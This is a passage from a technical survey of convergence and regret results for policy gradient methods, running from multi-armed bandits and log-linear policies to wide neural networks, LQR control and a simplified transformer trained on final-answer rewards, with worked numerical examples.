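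The proof of the upper bound splits the probability of choosing the worse arm, 1−p, into p(1−p) and (1−p)². The sum of the first part over all rounds grows only logarithmically for any constant step size. The second part is large only when the agent is unlikely to choose the better arm, so it accounts for the reward lost in failed runs. In the proof of the lower bound, an unlucky early streak pushes the better arm's probability below 1/(2T), after which the agent will probably not draw it again within T rounds.

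Baudry and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with rewards of ±1 and a gap of 0.1. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent lost more than it would have by choosing at random throughout.

| Step size | After 5,000 rounds | After 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 15.5% |

Larger steps reduce regret in the runs that succeed, so a few runs may make them look better than they are. The safe step size also depends on the gap, which the agent does not know in advance. With two arms, a step size of √(log T/T) works without knowledge of the gap, but the regret bound rises to the order of √(T log T).

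As the number of arms K grows, the step size must also shrink in proportion to 1/K. Baudry and colleagues conjecture that the critical step size is about 2Δ/K. They also identify a possible flaw in the 2023 proof of logarithmic regret.

*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a continuous-time approximation and finds a harder case. One arm is worse than the best by a small Δ, and many others are worse by 1. The two good arms gain probability as the bad arms lose it, but random fluctuations can put the second-best arm far ahead. By the time the bad arms are negligible, the policy may choose the second-best arm almost every time. With exact gradients and a uniform start, the best arm would stay ahead. Lattimore proves that regret can grow in proportion to the horizon T unless the step size is at most of order Δ², even when the number of arms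 is only logarithmic in T/Δ.

The companion paper *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) returns to ordinary discrete updates and proves regret of order K log(K) log(T)/η when η is at most Δ²/(120Δ_max log(TK)). Here Δ is now the smallest gap between the best arm and a suboptimal one, and Δ_max is the largest. Lattimore also thinks a corrected version of the 2023 proof would probably give regret polynomial in log T.

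Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove logarithmic regret in continuous time for step sizes below 2Δ/K when the reward noise has variance 1. This matches the threshold that Baudry and colleagues conjectured. The bound includes a constant that grows exponentially with K, which explains the apparent conflict with Lattimore's requirement of Δ². With ten arms, one 0.1 below the best and eight 1 below, a step size of 0.01 satisfies the condition, and the constant is about 4 × 10¹⁴. The agent can lose at most 1 per round, so the bound exceeds the largest possible loss throughout the first hundred trillion rounds. Lattimore's example has enough arms for the constant to exceed any possible loss within its horizon.

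### From bandits to longer problems

The failures carry over to MDPs immediately, because a bandit is an MDP with one state, but the guarantees don't. *Small steps no more* ranks the arms by fixed mean rewards and eliminates them from the bottom, but in an MDP the value of an action changes as the policy in later states improves. The paper lists the extension to general reinforcement learning as future work. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) goes beyond lookup tables, but its result still concerns bandits. It allows any constant step size when the arms share linear features that meet certain conditions.

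Sampled policy gradients have global convergence guarantees in MDPs, but with additional techniques. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* lists earlier proofs that use log-barrier or entropy penalties, truncated gradients or shrinking step sizes. Several of these proofs show that the error falls as 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors. These rates leave out constants that depend on the MDP, and such constants can be exponentially large for softmax policies.

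Chung and colleagues' evidence on the effect of baselines in MDPs is experimental. They trained agents in a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. The agents used NPG with exact Q-values for the actions they sampled, so the noise came only from which states and actions they visited. With the baseline set 1 below its minimum-variance value, the agents got stuck on policies that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines led to higher returns and more varied behavior, although the policies did not fully converge to the optimum. With the ordinary policy gradient, shifting the baseline up or down by the same amount made little difference.

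## What happens when the policy class cannot express every behavior?

A lookup table needs a parameter for every action in every state, which is impossible for a problem with 10³⁰ states. Practical policies have far fewer parameters and share them across states and actions. The policy class may then contain no optimal policy, and an update that improves one choice can make another worse.

The usual theory guarantees a good policy up to a gap that depends on the approximation error, meaning how far the class's best fit is from the true values. But this error is a poor guide to whether training finds the best action. Even in bandits, softmax policy gradient can succeed with a terrible fit, and a perfect fit doesn't guarantee success.

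### How shared features link actions

A log-linear policy describes each action in each state by a fixed list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(s,a). The action's score is θ·φ(s,a), the sum of the features weighted by the parameters, and a softmax turns scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(θ·φ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(θ·φ(s,b))

The tabular softmax is the special case in which every state–action pair has a feature of its own.

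In a bandit, the gradient of the expected reward is the sum of π(a)A(a)φ(a) over all arms. A step of size η therefore changes the score of arm b by

η · Σₐ π(a)A(a) [φ(a)·φ(b)]

In a lookup table, φ(a)·φ(b) is zero unless a and b are the same arm, so an arm's advantage affects only that arm's score. With shared features, it can affect the other arms' scores too.

The following bandit, from *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, has three arms but only two parameters. The last column shows how much one exact gradient step changes each score.

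| Arm | Reward | Features | Starting probability | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 12 | (8, 0) | 0.01 | +2.9η |
| Middle | 8 | (2, 5) | 0.495 | +19.6η |
| Worst | 4 | (2, 1) | 0.495 | +4.5η |

The worst arm's reward is below the policy's average, yet its score rises faster than the best arm's. Training mostly shifts probability from the worst arm to the middle one, which moves the parameters in the direction (2, 5) − (2, 1) = (0, 4). This raises the second parameter, which adds a little to the worst arm's score and nothing to the best arm's. With a separate parameter for each arm, the best arm's score would rise relative to the worst arm's from the first step and eventually become the highest of the three.

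From this starting point, the best arm's probability falls at every step, whatever the step size. The policy settles on the middle arm and earns 8 instead of 12.

The policy class contains policies arbitrarily close to optimal, because the rewards are exactly linear in the features. The parameters (1.5, 1) give the arms scores of 12, 8 and 4, and multiplying those parameters by a large number gives a policy that almost always chooses the best arm. However, gradient ascent does not reach these near-optimal policies from this starting point.

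### Q-NPG and the error that remains

The best-known guarantees for log-linear policies concern variants of natural policy gradient (NPG), which fit the values before updating the policy. Agarwal and colleagues analyze one called Q-NPG. In each iteration, it looks for the weights w that minimize

E[ (Q^π(s,a) − w·φ(s,a))² ]

over the states and actions that the current policy visits, with the length of w limited to W. It then adds ηw to θ. With a lookup table and exact values, the fit is perfect and this is ordinary NPG.

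Their theorem compares training with any fixed policy π̃. Suppose that no feature vector is longer than B and that η has a suitable value. The best of the first T policies then falls short of π̃, on average over the randomness in training, by at most

BW/(1−γ) · √(2 log|A|/T) + √(4|A|κε_stat/(1−γ)³) + √(4|A|ε_bias)/(1−γ)

The three terms have different sources:

- The optimization error shrinks as the number of iterations T grows.
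- The statistical error comes from fitting w to a finite sample. ε_stat is the extra squared error that this causes, compared with the best w.
- The transfer error comes from the features. ε_bias is the mean squared error of the best w on the states that π̃ visits, with actions drawn uniformly.

The proof follows the one for tabular NPG and tracks how much closer, in KL divergence, each step brings the policy to π̃. The performance difference lemma holds for any two policies, so π̃ doesn't have to be optimal or even belong to the policy class. If the optimal policy passes through states where the features fit badly, we can choose a slightly worse π̃ that avoids those states and add the difference between the two policies' values to the bound.

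The update uses the true advantages when the policy is a lookup table, but fitted advantages when the policy class is restricted. Each iteration therefore adds the fitting error at the states and actions π̃ visits. The KL divergences cancel from one iteration to the next, but the fitting errors do not, so their average stays in the bound however long training runs. More data removes only the part of this error that comes from sampling.

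The remaining error can be large. Suppose γ = 0.9, there are four actions, and the best fit is typically off by 0.1, so ε_bias = 0.01. The transfer term is then 4, in a problem where values range from 0 to 10. At γ = 0.99 it is 40 out of 100. Reducing the term to 0.1 at γ = 0.9 would require a typical error of 0.0025. These are upper bounds, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

The factor κ in the statistical term measures how well the training starts cover the features that matter for π̃. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some starting distribution over at most d² state–action pairs always keeps κ at or below d, and we can choose it from the features alone. With 100 yes-or-no features, this distribution keeps κ at or below 100, whereas starting uniformly over the 10³⁰ possible states guarantees only that the distribution mismatch coefficient is at most 10³⁰. The agent must still be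 able to start from the chosen pairs. If it fits w by stochastic gradient steps, halving the statistical term takes 16 times as many samples.

The statistical error is the difference between two linear functions, so if it is small on a few well-chosen state-action pairs, it is small everywhere. Good coverage of the features does not control the transfer error in this way, because the transfer error is what remains after the best linear fit and can be concentrated in states that training rarely visits. Bounding it by the error on the training distribution requires multiplying by a worst-case mismatch ratio, the kind of quantity that using κ avoids for the statistical error.

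The transfer error is zero for lookup tables and for linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features, so every policy's Q-values are too.

### Three bandits with almost the same error

Problems with similar approximation errors can have different outcomes, which suggests that the theorem doesn't describe what actually limits training. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2023) gives three bandits as examples. Each has four arms that pay 9, 8, 7 and 6, and two features per arm. The bandits differ only in which arm has which features. Each column of the table lists one bandit's four feature vectors, which are the rows of its feature matrix X.

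| | Bandit A | Bandit B | Bandit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm paying 9 | (0, −2) | (0, −2) | (−1, 0) |
| Arm paying 8 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −2) |
| Arm paying 7 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Arm paying 6 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Approximation error | 14.23 | 14.32 | 14.56 |
| Softmax policy gradient | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| NPG | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The approximation error here is the distance between the vector of true rewards and its best linear fit. The worst possible policy loses only 3, so a guarantee with an error of 14 is uninformative for all three bandits. NPG and softmax policy gradient nevertheless both find the best arm in bandit A. Mei and colleagues plotted runs with a step size of 0.2, using 85 iterations for NPG and 8.5 million for softmax policy gradient.

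The results for NPG are easy to explain. In this version, every step adds the same vector to θ, the least-squares fit (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀr, where r is the vector of rewards. The arms' scores therefore grow in proportion to their fitted rewards

r̂ = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀr

and the arm with the highest fitted reward eventually wins. Mei and colleagues prove that NPG converges to the best arm from every starting point if and only if that arm's fitted reward is strictly the highest. Convergence is then exponentially fast.

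We can check this by hand, because XᵀX is 5 times the identity matrix in all three bandits. In bandit C, Xᵀr = (3, −9), so the fitted weights are (0.6, −1.8) and the fitted rewards are −0.6, 3.6, −1.8 and 1.2. The second arm has the highest fitted reward, and each step multiplies its odds against the best arm by exp(4.2η). The fitted rewards are 4.4, −0.8, −2.2 and 1.6 in bandit A, and 4, −2, −1 and 2 in bandit B. Most of these are far from the true rewards, but the best arm has the highest fitted reward in both bandits.

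This version of NPG weights every arm equally in the fit. NPG based on the Fisher matrix weights the arms by their current probabilities, so its fit changes during training and the exact condition does not apply directly.

The three bandits are weaker evidence against approximation error than they seem. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't affect softmax policy gradient, but these features cannot represent such a shift, and that limitation accounts for most of the error. If the fit can include a constant, the errors drop to 0.32, 1.58 and 0.63, and the largest is now in bandit B, where softmax policy gradient fails. With a constant feature, NPG would succeed on all three bandits, even though the feature doesn't change which probabilities a softmax can express.

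Softmax policy gradient can fail even without approximation error, as it can on the three-armed bandit with rewards of 12, 8 and 4. Mei and colleagues used a similar counterexample to settle an open question, showing that exactly linear rewards do not guarantee success.

Conversely, suppose that three arms give rewards of 100, 1 and 0 and have a single feature with values 3, 2 and 1. The best straight-line fit, even with a constant, misses the middle arm's reward by about 33. But the gradient with respect to the one parameter is the covariance between feature and reward under the current policy, which is always positive because the feature ranks the arms in the same order as the rewards. The parameter therefore rises without limit, and the policy converges to the best arm from any starting point.

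### When softmax policy gradient finds the best arm

With several features, the corresponding requirement is that some weight vector w gives the arms scores in the same order as their rewards. The scores need not be close to the rewards. In bandit A, w = (−1, −1) gives scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. In bandit C, w = (−3, −1) gives 3, 2, −1 and −6.

No w works for bandit B. If w = (u, v), the scores are

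−2v, v, −u, 2u

The first score must exceed the second, so −2v > v and v is negative. The third must exceed the fourth, so −u > 2u and u is negative. But the second score, v, must also exceed the third, −u, which is impossible because v is negative and −u is positive.

When a suitable w exists, the slope of the expected reward in the direction w is

Σ π(i)π(j)(sᵢ − sⱼ)(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where s = Xw and the sum is over all pairs of arms. No term is negative, because the scores and the rewards agree on which arm of each pair is better. The slope is therefore positive everywhere, and training cannot stop at any finite parameters.

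In bandit B, with parameters θ = (u, v), the arm paying 9 has score −2v and the arm paying 8 has score v. A policy that favors the arm paying 8 over the arm paying 9 has a positive v, which must pass through 0 before the policy can favor the best arm. At v = 0, both arms have a score of 0. The other two arms have scores of −u and 2u, which cannot both be negative, so at least one of them is as likely as the best arm. The expected reward at v = 0 is therefore at most about 7.66. A policy that nearly always picks the arm paying 8 earns more than that, so its expected reward would have to fall before it could favor the best arm. Gradient ascent with small steps never lowers the expected reward, so it cannot take the policy there.

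The trap is wider than this argument shows, because *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* proves that once v is above 1, every further step raises it, whatever the step size. Mei and colleagues cite an earlier proof that some feature matrices create exponentially many such local optima.

But a correct ordering is not sufficient. It prevents training from stopping at finite parameters, but the policy can still drift toward a suboptimal arm as the parameters go to infinity. In the bandit with rewards of 12, 8 and 4, the rewards are linear in the features, so a correct ordering exists, but training still ends at the middle arm.

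Mei and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by also requiring that φ(a)·φ(a) exceed φ(a)·φ(b) for every two different arms a and b. The two conditions together are not sufficient, contrary to their theorem. Several of them later found a counterexample that meets both conditions, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and features (0, −1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0).

Their replacement condition concerns what happens when training shifts probability between two arms. Let a⋆ be the best arm. For any arm i that pays more than both j and k, the new condition requires

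[φ(i) − φ(j)] · [φ(a⋆) − φ(k)] ≥ 0

with strict inequality when i = a⋆ or j = k. A shift of probability from arm j to the better arm i moves the parameters along φ(i) − φ(j). The condition ensures that such a shift never lowers the best arm's score relative to arm k. In the bandit with rewards of 12, 8 and 4, shifting probability from the worst arm to the middle one gives (0, 4)·(6, −1) = −4, which violates it.

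Exact softmax policy gradient with a small enough constant step converges to the best arm from every starting point if no two arms have the same reward, a correct ordering exists, and this condition holds. To prove this, we suppose that the policy converges to a suboptimal arm a. The condition makes the best arm's probability grow relative to that of every arm with a lower reward than a, until those arms' probabilities are negligible by comparison. The expected reward then rises above a's reward and never falls afterwards, so it cannot converge to a's reward, which contradicts the assumption.

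Bandit A meets the condition, but bandit C does not, because (−1, 2)·(−1, −1) = −1. The evidence that softmax policy gradient succeeds on bandit C is therefore the run that Mei and colleagues plotted. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In another of their runs, softmax policy gradient found the best of six arms even though no w could order them correctly.

Under the same conditions, the method also converges when it samples one arm per step. If the step size is small enough, the expected shortfall after T steps is at most

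2/(ηcμT)

where c depends on the gaps between rewards and between the ordered scores. The factor μ is 1/E[1/p²], where p is the best arm's lowest probability during training. This is a 1/T rate, but the theorem assumes that μ is above zero, and μ can be extremely small. The permitted step size can be tiny as well. For bandit A with noiseless rewards, it is at most about 5 × 10⁻¹³, and the bound stays above 1 for at least the first 10¹⁶ steps. Larger constant steps also lead to the best arm eventually, with an average shortfall that falls at the order of log(T)/T, but the point at which this rate begins can differ from run to run.

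### From bandits to continuous problems

These conditions rely on each arm having a fixed reward. In a longer problem, Q-values replace the rewards, and their order can change as the policy improves. Mei and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for the features to preserve the order of the optimal policy's Q-values in every state. Near the optimum, each update would then move the parameters further in a good direction. Far from the optimum, the current Q-values may rank the actions differently, and the argument no longer holds.

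Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, avoid the ordering problem with a much stronger assumption. They study MDPs with possibly continuous states and actions, and minimize cost plus β times the KL divergence from a fixed reference distribution over actions. They assume that for every policy with bounded scores, the regularized Q-values are a linear function of the features plus an amount that depends only on the state. Linear MDPs satisfy this assumption. Under it, the approximation error is zero throughout training, apart from an offset that does not affect the softmax.

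Under this assumption, the gradient has a simple form:

∇V = β/(1−γ) · F(θ − θ_π)

Here F is the Fisher matrix of the current policy, and θ_π contains the parameters whose scores equal −Q/β, up to the state's offset. If F is invertible, the gradient is zero only when θ = θ_π, and the policy is then optimal for the penalized objective. The proof also requires F to stay safely invertible during training, which it does if the parameters stay bounded.

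The penalty can keep the parameters bounded. Gradient descent never raises the objective and the costs are bounded, so the parameters cannot go to infinity if the penalty would go to infinity with them. For the penalty to grow this way, the highest-scoring actions must have probability zero under the reference distribution, whichever direction the parameters take. Sine and cosine features of the action can meet this requirement, but piecewise-linear "hat" features may not. In one example with hat features and actions between 0 and 1, the scores are highest across the whole middle third, and the penalty never exceeds log 3 however large the parameters become. With finitely many actions, the penalty is always bounded if the reference gives each action some probability, so this proof complements the tabular results but does not replace them.

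When the conditions hold, the gap between the penalized objective and its minimum shrinks exponentially with training time, at a rate that depends on the initial parameters. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Chen, Šiška and Szpruch acknowledge that the linearity assumption will not always hold in practice, and their bound has no term for approximation error.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

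Partial observation also restricts the policy class, because an agent without memory must act the same way in states it cannot tell apart. This can lower the best value the agent can attain, as in the earlier example of two indistinguishable situations. It can also create a local optimum even when the class still contains an optimal policy.

Suppose that an agent chooses between left and right twice in a row. It earns 1 for going left both times, 0.6 for going right both times and nothing otherwise. It sees the same thing at both decisions and does not remember its first choice, so it goes left with the same probability p each time. Its expected reward is

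p² + 0.6(1−p)²

The slope is 3.2p − 1.2, which is negative when p is below 0.375. Gradient ascent starting there lowers p toward zero, where the agent always goes right and earns 0.6. Always going left would earn 1 and requires no memory.

The trap disappears if the agent remembers its first choice. It can then learn to repeat that choice, and once it does, starting with left is better. The memoryless class cannot express this intermediate policy, so it is not closed under policy improvement. Bhandari and Russo use this closure condition to rule out bad stationary points.

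Treating the full history of observations as the state removes the restriction in principle, and the tabular guarantees apply again if training covers every history. But with 10 possible observations per step, there are 10²⁰ histories after 20 steps. A policy for that many histories must share parameters between them, which brings back the problems of shared features.

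## What has been proved for neural-network policies?

A log-linear policy shares parameters across states but has fixed features, whereas a neural network learns its features, so the same change in its weights can affect the policy differently at different points in training. The policy's scores are therefore no longer linear in the parameters, which adds a second source of non-concavity. Most proofs avoid this problem by assuming either that the network is so wide that its behavior becomes simple or that it fits each update accurately.

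### Wide networks that stay near their starting weights

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*, study a network with one hidden layer of m neurons. The input x is a vector of length 1 that encodes a state and an action, and the output is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ bᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x)

Each output weight bᵢ is set to +1 or −1 at random. Training adjusts only the vectors wᵢ, which start at random with a length of about 1. The policy is a softmax over τf(x), where τ is a positive multiplier.

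A neuron is active when wᵢ·x is positive. As long as no neuron switches on or off, f is linear in the weights, with a feature vector bᵢx/√m for each active neuron and zeros for the others. The policy is then log-linear, with very many random features. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel regime, or lazy training.

Width keeps most neurons from switching. If all the weights together move a distance R, the output can change by an amount proportional to R, whatever the width. But in a network of m neurons, a typical neuron's weights move only R/√m. With R = 10, that distance is 1 in a network of 100 neurons, which is as large as the neuron's initial weight vector, but only 0.01 in a network of a million. In the wider network, for a given input, only the few neurons whose wᵢ·x was already close to zero switch. The proof also assumes that the agent's states and actions are not concentrated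 where wᵢ·x is close to zero.

Wang and colleagues then apply the natural policy gradient (NPG) argument to the nearly linear network. The best of the first T policies has an expected shortfall of order

log|A| / ((1−γ)√T)

with values scaled by 1−γ, so that they measure average reward per step. The theorem needs a width of order R¹⁰T⁶, and a number of samples per update of order R²T². Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many updates and 4⁶ = 4,096 times the width. For R = 2 and T = 100, R¹⁰T⁶ is about 10¹⁵, and the theorem multiplies this by a constant that it does not specify.

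The weights stay within a distance R of their starting values, so the score f stays bounded. NPG can still approach a deterministic policy because it raises the multiplier τ at every update, to about √T by the end. For the ordinary policy gradient, τ stays at 1, and the theorem requires a width of order R¹⁸T⁸. It guarantees only a stationary point, which is nearly optimal if the linearized network can represent a certain function of the optimal policy's visits. But because f is bounded and τ does not grow, every action keeps some minimum probability. For a fixed R, more width alone therefore cannot bring the policy arbitrarily close to a deterministic optimum.

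Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy*, prove a similar 1/√K rate for K iterations of a PPO variant that replaces clipping with a KL penalty toward the previous policy. At each iteration, one network estimates the Q-values, which determine the ideal new policy through a multiplicative update. Stochastic gradient descent then fits a second network to the scores of that ideal policy.

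Ordinary PPO has no such fitting step. The theorem requires a policy network whose width grows as K⁶ and a number of fitting steps per iteration that grows as K³ (a million for K = 100). Fitting errors in the policy network do more harm than errors in the Q-values, because the policy network must reproduce the accumulated effect of all the updates so far. By the hundredth iteration, the bound weights policy error 100 times as heavily as Q-value error, apart from coverage factors.

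### What the critic and the data must provide

Both proofs use a critic, a second network that estimates the Q-values of the current policy. They assume that the linearized network can represent the Q-values of every policy using weights within R of their starting values. This assumption is much stronger than knowing that a wide network can approximate any continuous function, because that approximation might require weights far from their starting values. Increasing R from 2 to 20 multiplies the required width for NPG by 10¹⁰.

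The critic learns by temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate toward the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This method can diverge with nonlinear networks, but the linearization prevents that. The theorem of Wang and colleagues requires the number of critic steps before each policy update to grow at least in proportion to the width. A network of 10¹⁵ neurons would therefore need on the order of 10¹⁵ critic steps per update.

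The policy and the critic must also have the same architecture and initial weights. Their features then nearly match, so a critic that fits the Q-values well also gives an accurate natural-gradient direction.

The coverage condition concerns the ratio of how often the optimal policy visits each state–action pair to how often the current policy does. Wang and colleagues assume that the root mean square of this ratio stays below a fixed constant throughout training. In a bandit where the current policy chooses the best arm with probability p, the root mean square is 1/√p, so the assumption excludes runs in which the best action becomes extremely rare.

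Liu and colleagues partly avoid this by sampling actions uniformly when they fit the policy network, but they still train the critic on actions from the current policy. In a bandit where the best arm has probability 0.001, the width required for the critic includes a coverage factor of about a million.

### A network as a distribution of neurons

In lazy training, the network barely learns any features. Agazzi and Lu (2020), in *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks*, study a different limit in which features can change substantially. They divide the output by the number of neurons N, not by its square root:

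f(s,a) = (1/N) Σᵢ ψ(s,a; wᵢ)

Here ψ is one neuron's contribution, and wᵢ includes neuron i's output weight. Each contribution is now so small that, however wide the network is, the output can change by a fixed amount only if typical neurons also change by a fixed amount.

The order of the neurons does not matter, so a distribution over possible neurons describes the whole network. The output is the average of ψ over this distribution, so it is linear in the distribution even though it is nonlinear in the weights. This linearity makes the analysis possible. During training, each neuron follows its own gradient, and the distribution shifts continuously as the neurons move. This description is called the mean-field limit because each neuron is affected by the others only through their average.

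The objective includes a KL penalty of weight β toward a uniform policy. In a bandit with continuous actions, the best policy is then proportional to exp(r(a)/β), so the network's score f(a) should equal r(a)/β plus a constant. Without the penalty, the best policy would generally need infinite scores, and the distribution of neurons could not converge.

To see why a stationary point is optimal in this bandit, let

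e(a) = r(a) − βf(a) − c

be the remaining error, where the constant c makes its average under the policy zero. Suppose each neuron multiplies a hidden unit φ(a) by an output weight. The gradient for the output weight is then the policy's average of φ(a)e(a). At a stationary point, this average is zero for every neuron in the network.

If the network contains every possible kind of hidden unit, the error e is uncorrelated with all of them. If combinations of hidden units can also approximate any function, they can approximate e itself. The average of e² must then be zero, and the policy is optimal for the penalized objective. A finite network can get stuck at a suboptimal policy because it may lack a hidden unit that would reduce the error.

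The initial distribution must therefore be broad enough. Setting the output weights to zero and drawing the hidden weights from a Gaussian suffices. A continuous flow preserves this breadth for any finite time but might lose it in the limit. Agazzi and Lu rule this out by showing that, near a bad stationary point, the output weights of some neurons would keep growing, so the distribution could not settle there.

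They prove that if training converges, the limit is optimal. They don't prove that it converges, and they give no rate. The proof also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. In their experiments, networks of 800 neurons learned a bandit and an MDP with 100 states and 100 actions, with β = 0.2. The error fell steadily in every run, but at different speeds. The optimal Q-values came from a random network of five neurons, so a network of 800 could easily represent them.

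*Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized MDPs with Neural Network Approximation* (2022) addresses the missing question of convergence for the same kind of network. Strong regularization is one way to obtain convergence, because a penalty with enough curvature can outweigh the non-concavity of the reward and leave a single stationary point. In the mean-field setting, such a penalty can apply directly to the distribution of neurons.

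This approach can lower the final reward even with one parameter. In the earlier two-choice example, an agent without memory earned p² + 0.6(1−p)² by going left with probability p, and gradient ascent could get stuck at p = 0 with a reward of 0.6. Suppose we subtract the penalty (λ/2)(p − ½)². At λ = 4, the objective is concave and its slope is 0.8(1−p), so training reaches p = 1 and the full reward of 1. At λ = 8, the objective is also concave, so training converges to its maximum, but that is at p = 0.583, where the reward is only 0.44. This is less than the 0.6 at the local optimum that the penalty removed.

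### Any network, if it fits each update

Alfano, Yuan and Rebeschini (2023), in *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization*, allow any class of functions, including deep networks. In the KL version of their method, the policy after update t is a softmax over ηₜfₜ₊₁, where ηₜ is the step size. An exact mirror descent step would require

fₜ₊₁ = Qₜ + (ηₜ₋₁/ηₜ) fₜ

in every state, where Qₜ contains the current policy's Q-values. A network usually cannot satisfy this exactly, so the algorithm trains it to predict the right side by least squares.

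The proof analyzes the policies the network produces rather than the network's weights. Choosing the new action probabilities in each state is a convex problem once the scores are fitted. The network's non-convexity affects the result only through the regression error, and the theorem assumes the expected squared error is at most ε_fit at every update.

Two coverage constants also appear. The first, ν, bounds the ratio between the optimal policy's visits to any state and the current policy's. The second, C, measures how well the regression data cover the state–action pairs that matter. If the step size grows by a factor of at least ν/(ν−1) at each update, the expected shortfall after T updates is at most

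(1/(1−γ)) · (1 − 1/ν)ᵀ · (1 + D₀/(η₀(ν−1))) + (2(1+ν)/(1−γ)) · √(C·ε_fit)

where D₀ is the initial policy's average divergence from the optimal one.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and ν = C = 10. The first term shrinks by 10% per update, so it falls about a thousandfold after 66 updates. But if the regression is typically off by 0.01, the second term is about 7, in a problem where values range from 0 to 10. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a typical error of about 0.00014. This is a worst-case bound, but it shows how accurate the regression must be for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

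The assumption leaves open whether gradient descent can train the network that accurately. For wide networks with one hidden layer, Alfano and colleagues answer this question using an existing analysis of supervised learning. The number of samples needed for a shortfall of ε grows as 1/ε⁴, possibly multiplied by a further power of 1/ε. The result applies only when ε is above an error floor that does not shrink to zero.

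They also tested the method on two small control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a two-link arm, where several versions performed about as well as PPO. Those runs used estimated Q-values and a constant step size, so the theorem's slower 1/T rate is the relevant one. The scores do not measure the size of the regression errors.

### Exact results for small control problems

Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026), in *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, prove convergence for a finite network without assuming that each update is accurate. The system has a single number x as its state and moves to ax + bu under control u. The policy adds a network with one hidden layer to a controller K₀x that already keeps the system stable:

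u = K₀x + Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼx)

A neuron with positive wⱼ is active only when x is positive, and one with negative wⱼ only when x is negative. The network therefore multiplies x by one gain, K₁, when x is positive and by another, K₂, when x is negative. For example, K₁ is K₀ plus the sum of vⱼwⱼ over neurons with positive wⱼ.

Suppose the cost has slope g with respect to K₁. A gradient step of size η changes vⱼ by −ηgwⱼ and wⱼ by −ηgvⱼ. If no neuron changes sides, K₁ then changes by

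−ηg · Σⱼ(vⱼ² + wⱼ²) + η²g² · Σⱼ vⱼwⱼ

The first term is an ordinary gradient step on K₁, multiplied by the sum of squared weights, so the effective step size changes as the network trains. The second term is small if η is small.

If starting states occur on both sides of zero, the cost satisfies gradient domination in the two gains, as it does for the linear quadratic regulator with a linear controller. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe also account for the changing step size and the neurons that switch sides. They prove that with exact gradients, suitable random initial weights and a small enough step size, every controller during training is stable and the excess cost shrinks geometrically. The probability of failure falls exponentially with width, while the permitted step size and guaranteed rate do not depend on width.

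Two neurons are enough to represent the optimal controller, so the theorem is only about whether the algorithm finds it. The setting is also very simple, because the optimal controller is linear and the algorithm starts from a stable one.

*From Ticks to Flows* (Tiwari, Kotwal and Konidaris, 2026) studies infinitely wide, linearized networks in continuous time. It derives equations that use five time-dependent variables to describe how one gradient step changes the distribution of states the agent visits. This addresses a difficulty that supervised learning does not have, since a reinforcement learner's data change whenever its policy does. The main result does not establish that these changes lead to an optimal policy, although the agent did learn a nearly optimal one in a small control task.

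### A transformer that learns to reason from final answers

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The input lists the links of two separate chains of n points each, in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point on one of the chains. The model must name the last point of that chain. It outputs one point at a time and stops when it reaches the end of either chain. It receives a reward of 1 for the correct end and 0 for the other, with no reward for intermediate steps.

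Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this task in a single step for all chain lengths. With intermediate steps, one layer is enough, because the model can follow the links one by one. But a model that moves back and forth along the correct chain can also earn nearly the full reward, so the reward alone does not determine which method the model will learn.

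The theorem covers a single attention layer without the usual softmax, trained with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Only the attention weights change, and they start out treating all points alike. The initial model must be somewhat more likely to step forward than backward and have some chance of switching chains.

Whether training succeeds depends on the share of easy examples, which start within a fixed number of steps of the end. If this share is c, the model learns to step forward with probability at least 1−ε, from any point on the chain, in time of order n²/(cε²). The proof also requires all other examples to start far from the end, but in experiments training succeeded without this condition. If every example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behavior stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

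The reason is that jumps erase the learning signal. Once the model jumps to a point not next to its current one, the symmetry of the task makes it equally likely to finish at either end, so its expected reward is ½ whatever it did before. If the chance of a jump is 0.2 per step, the model completes three steps without a jump about half the time, but 50 steps only about once in 70,000 attempts.

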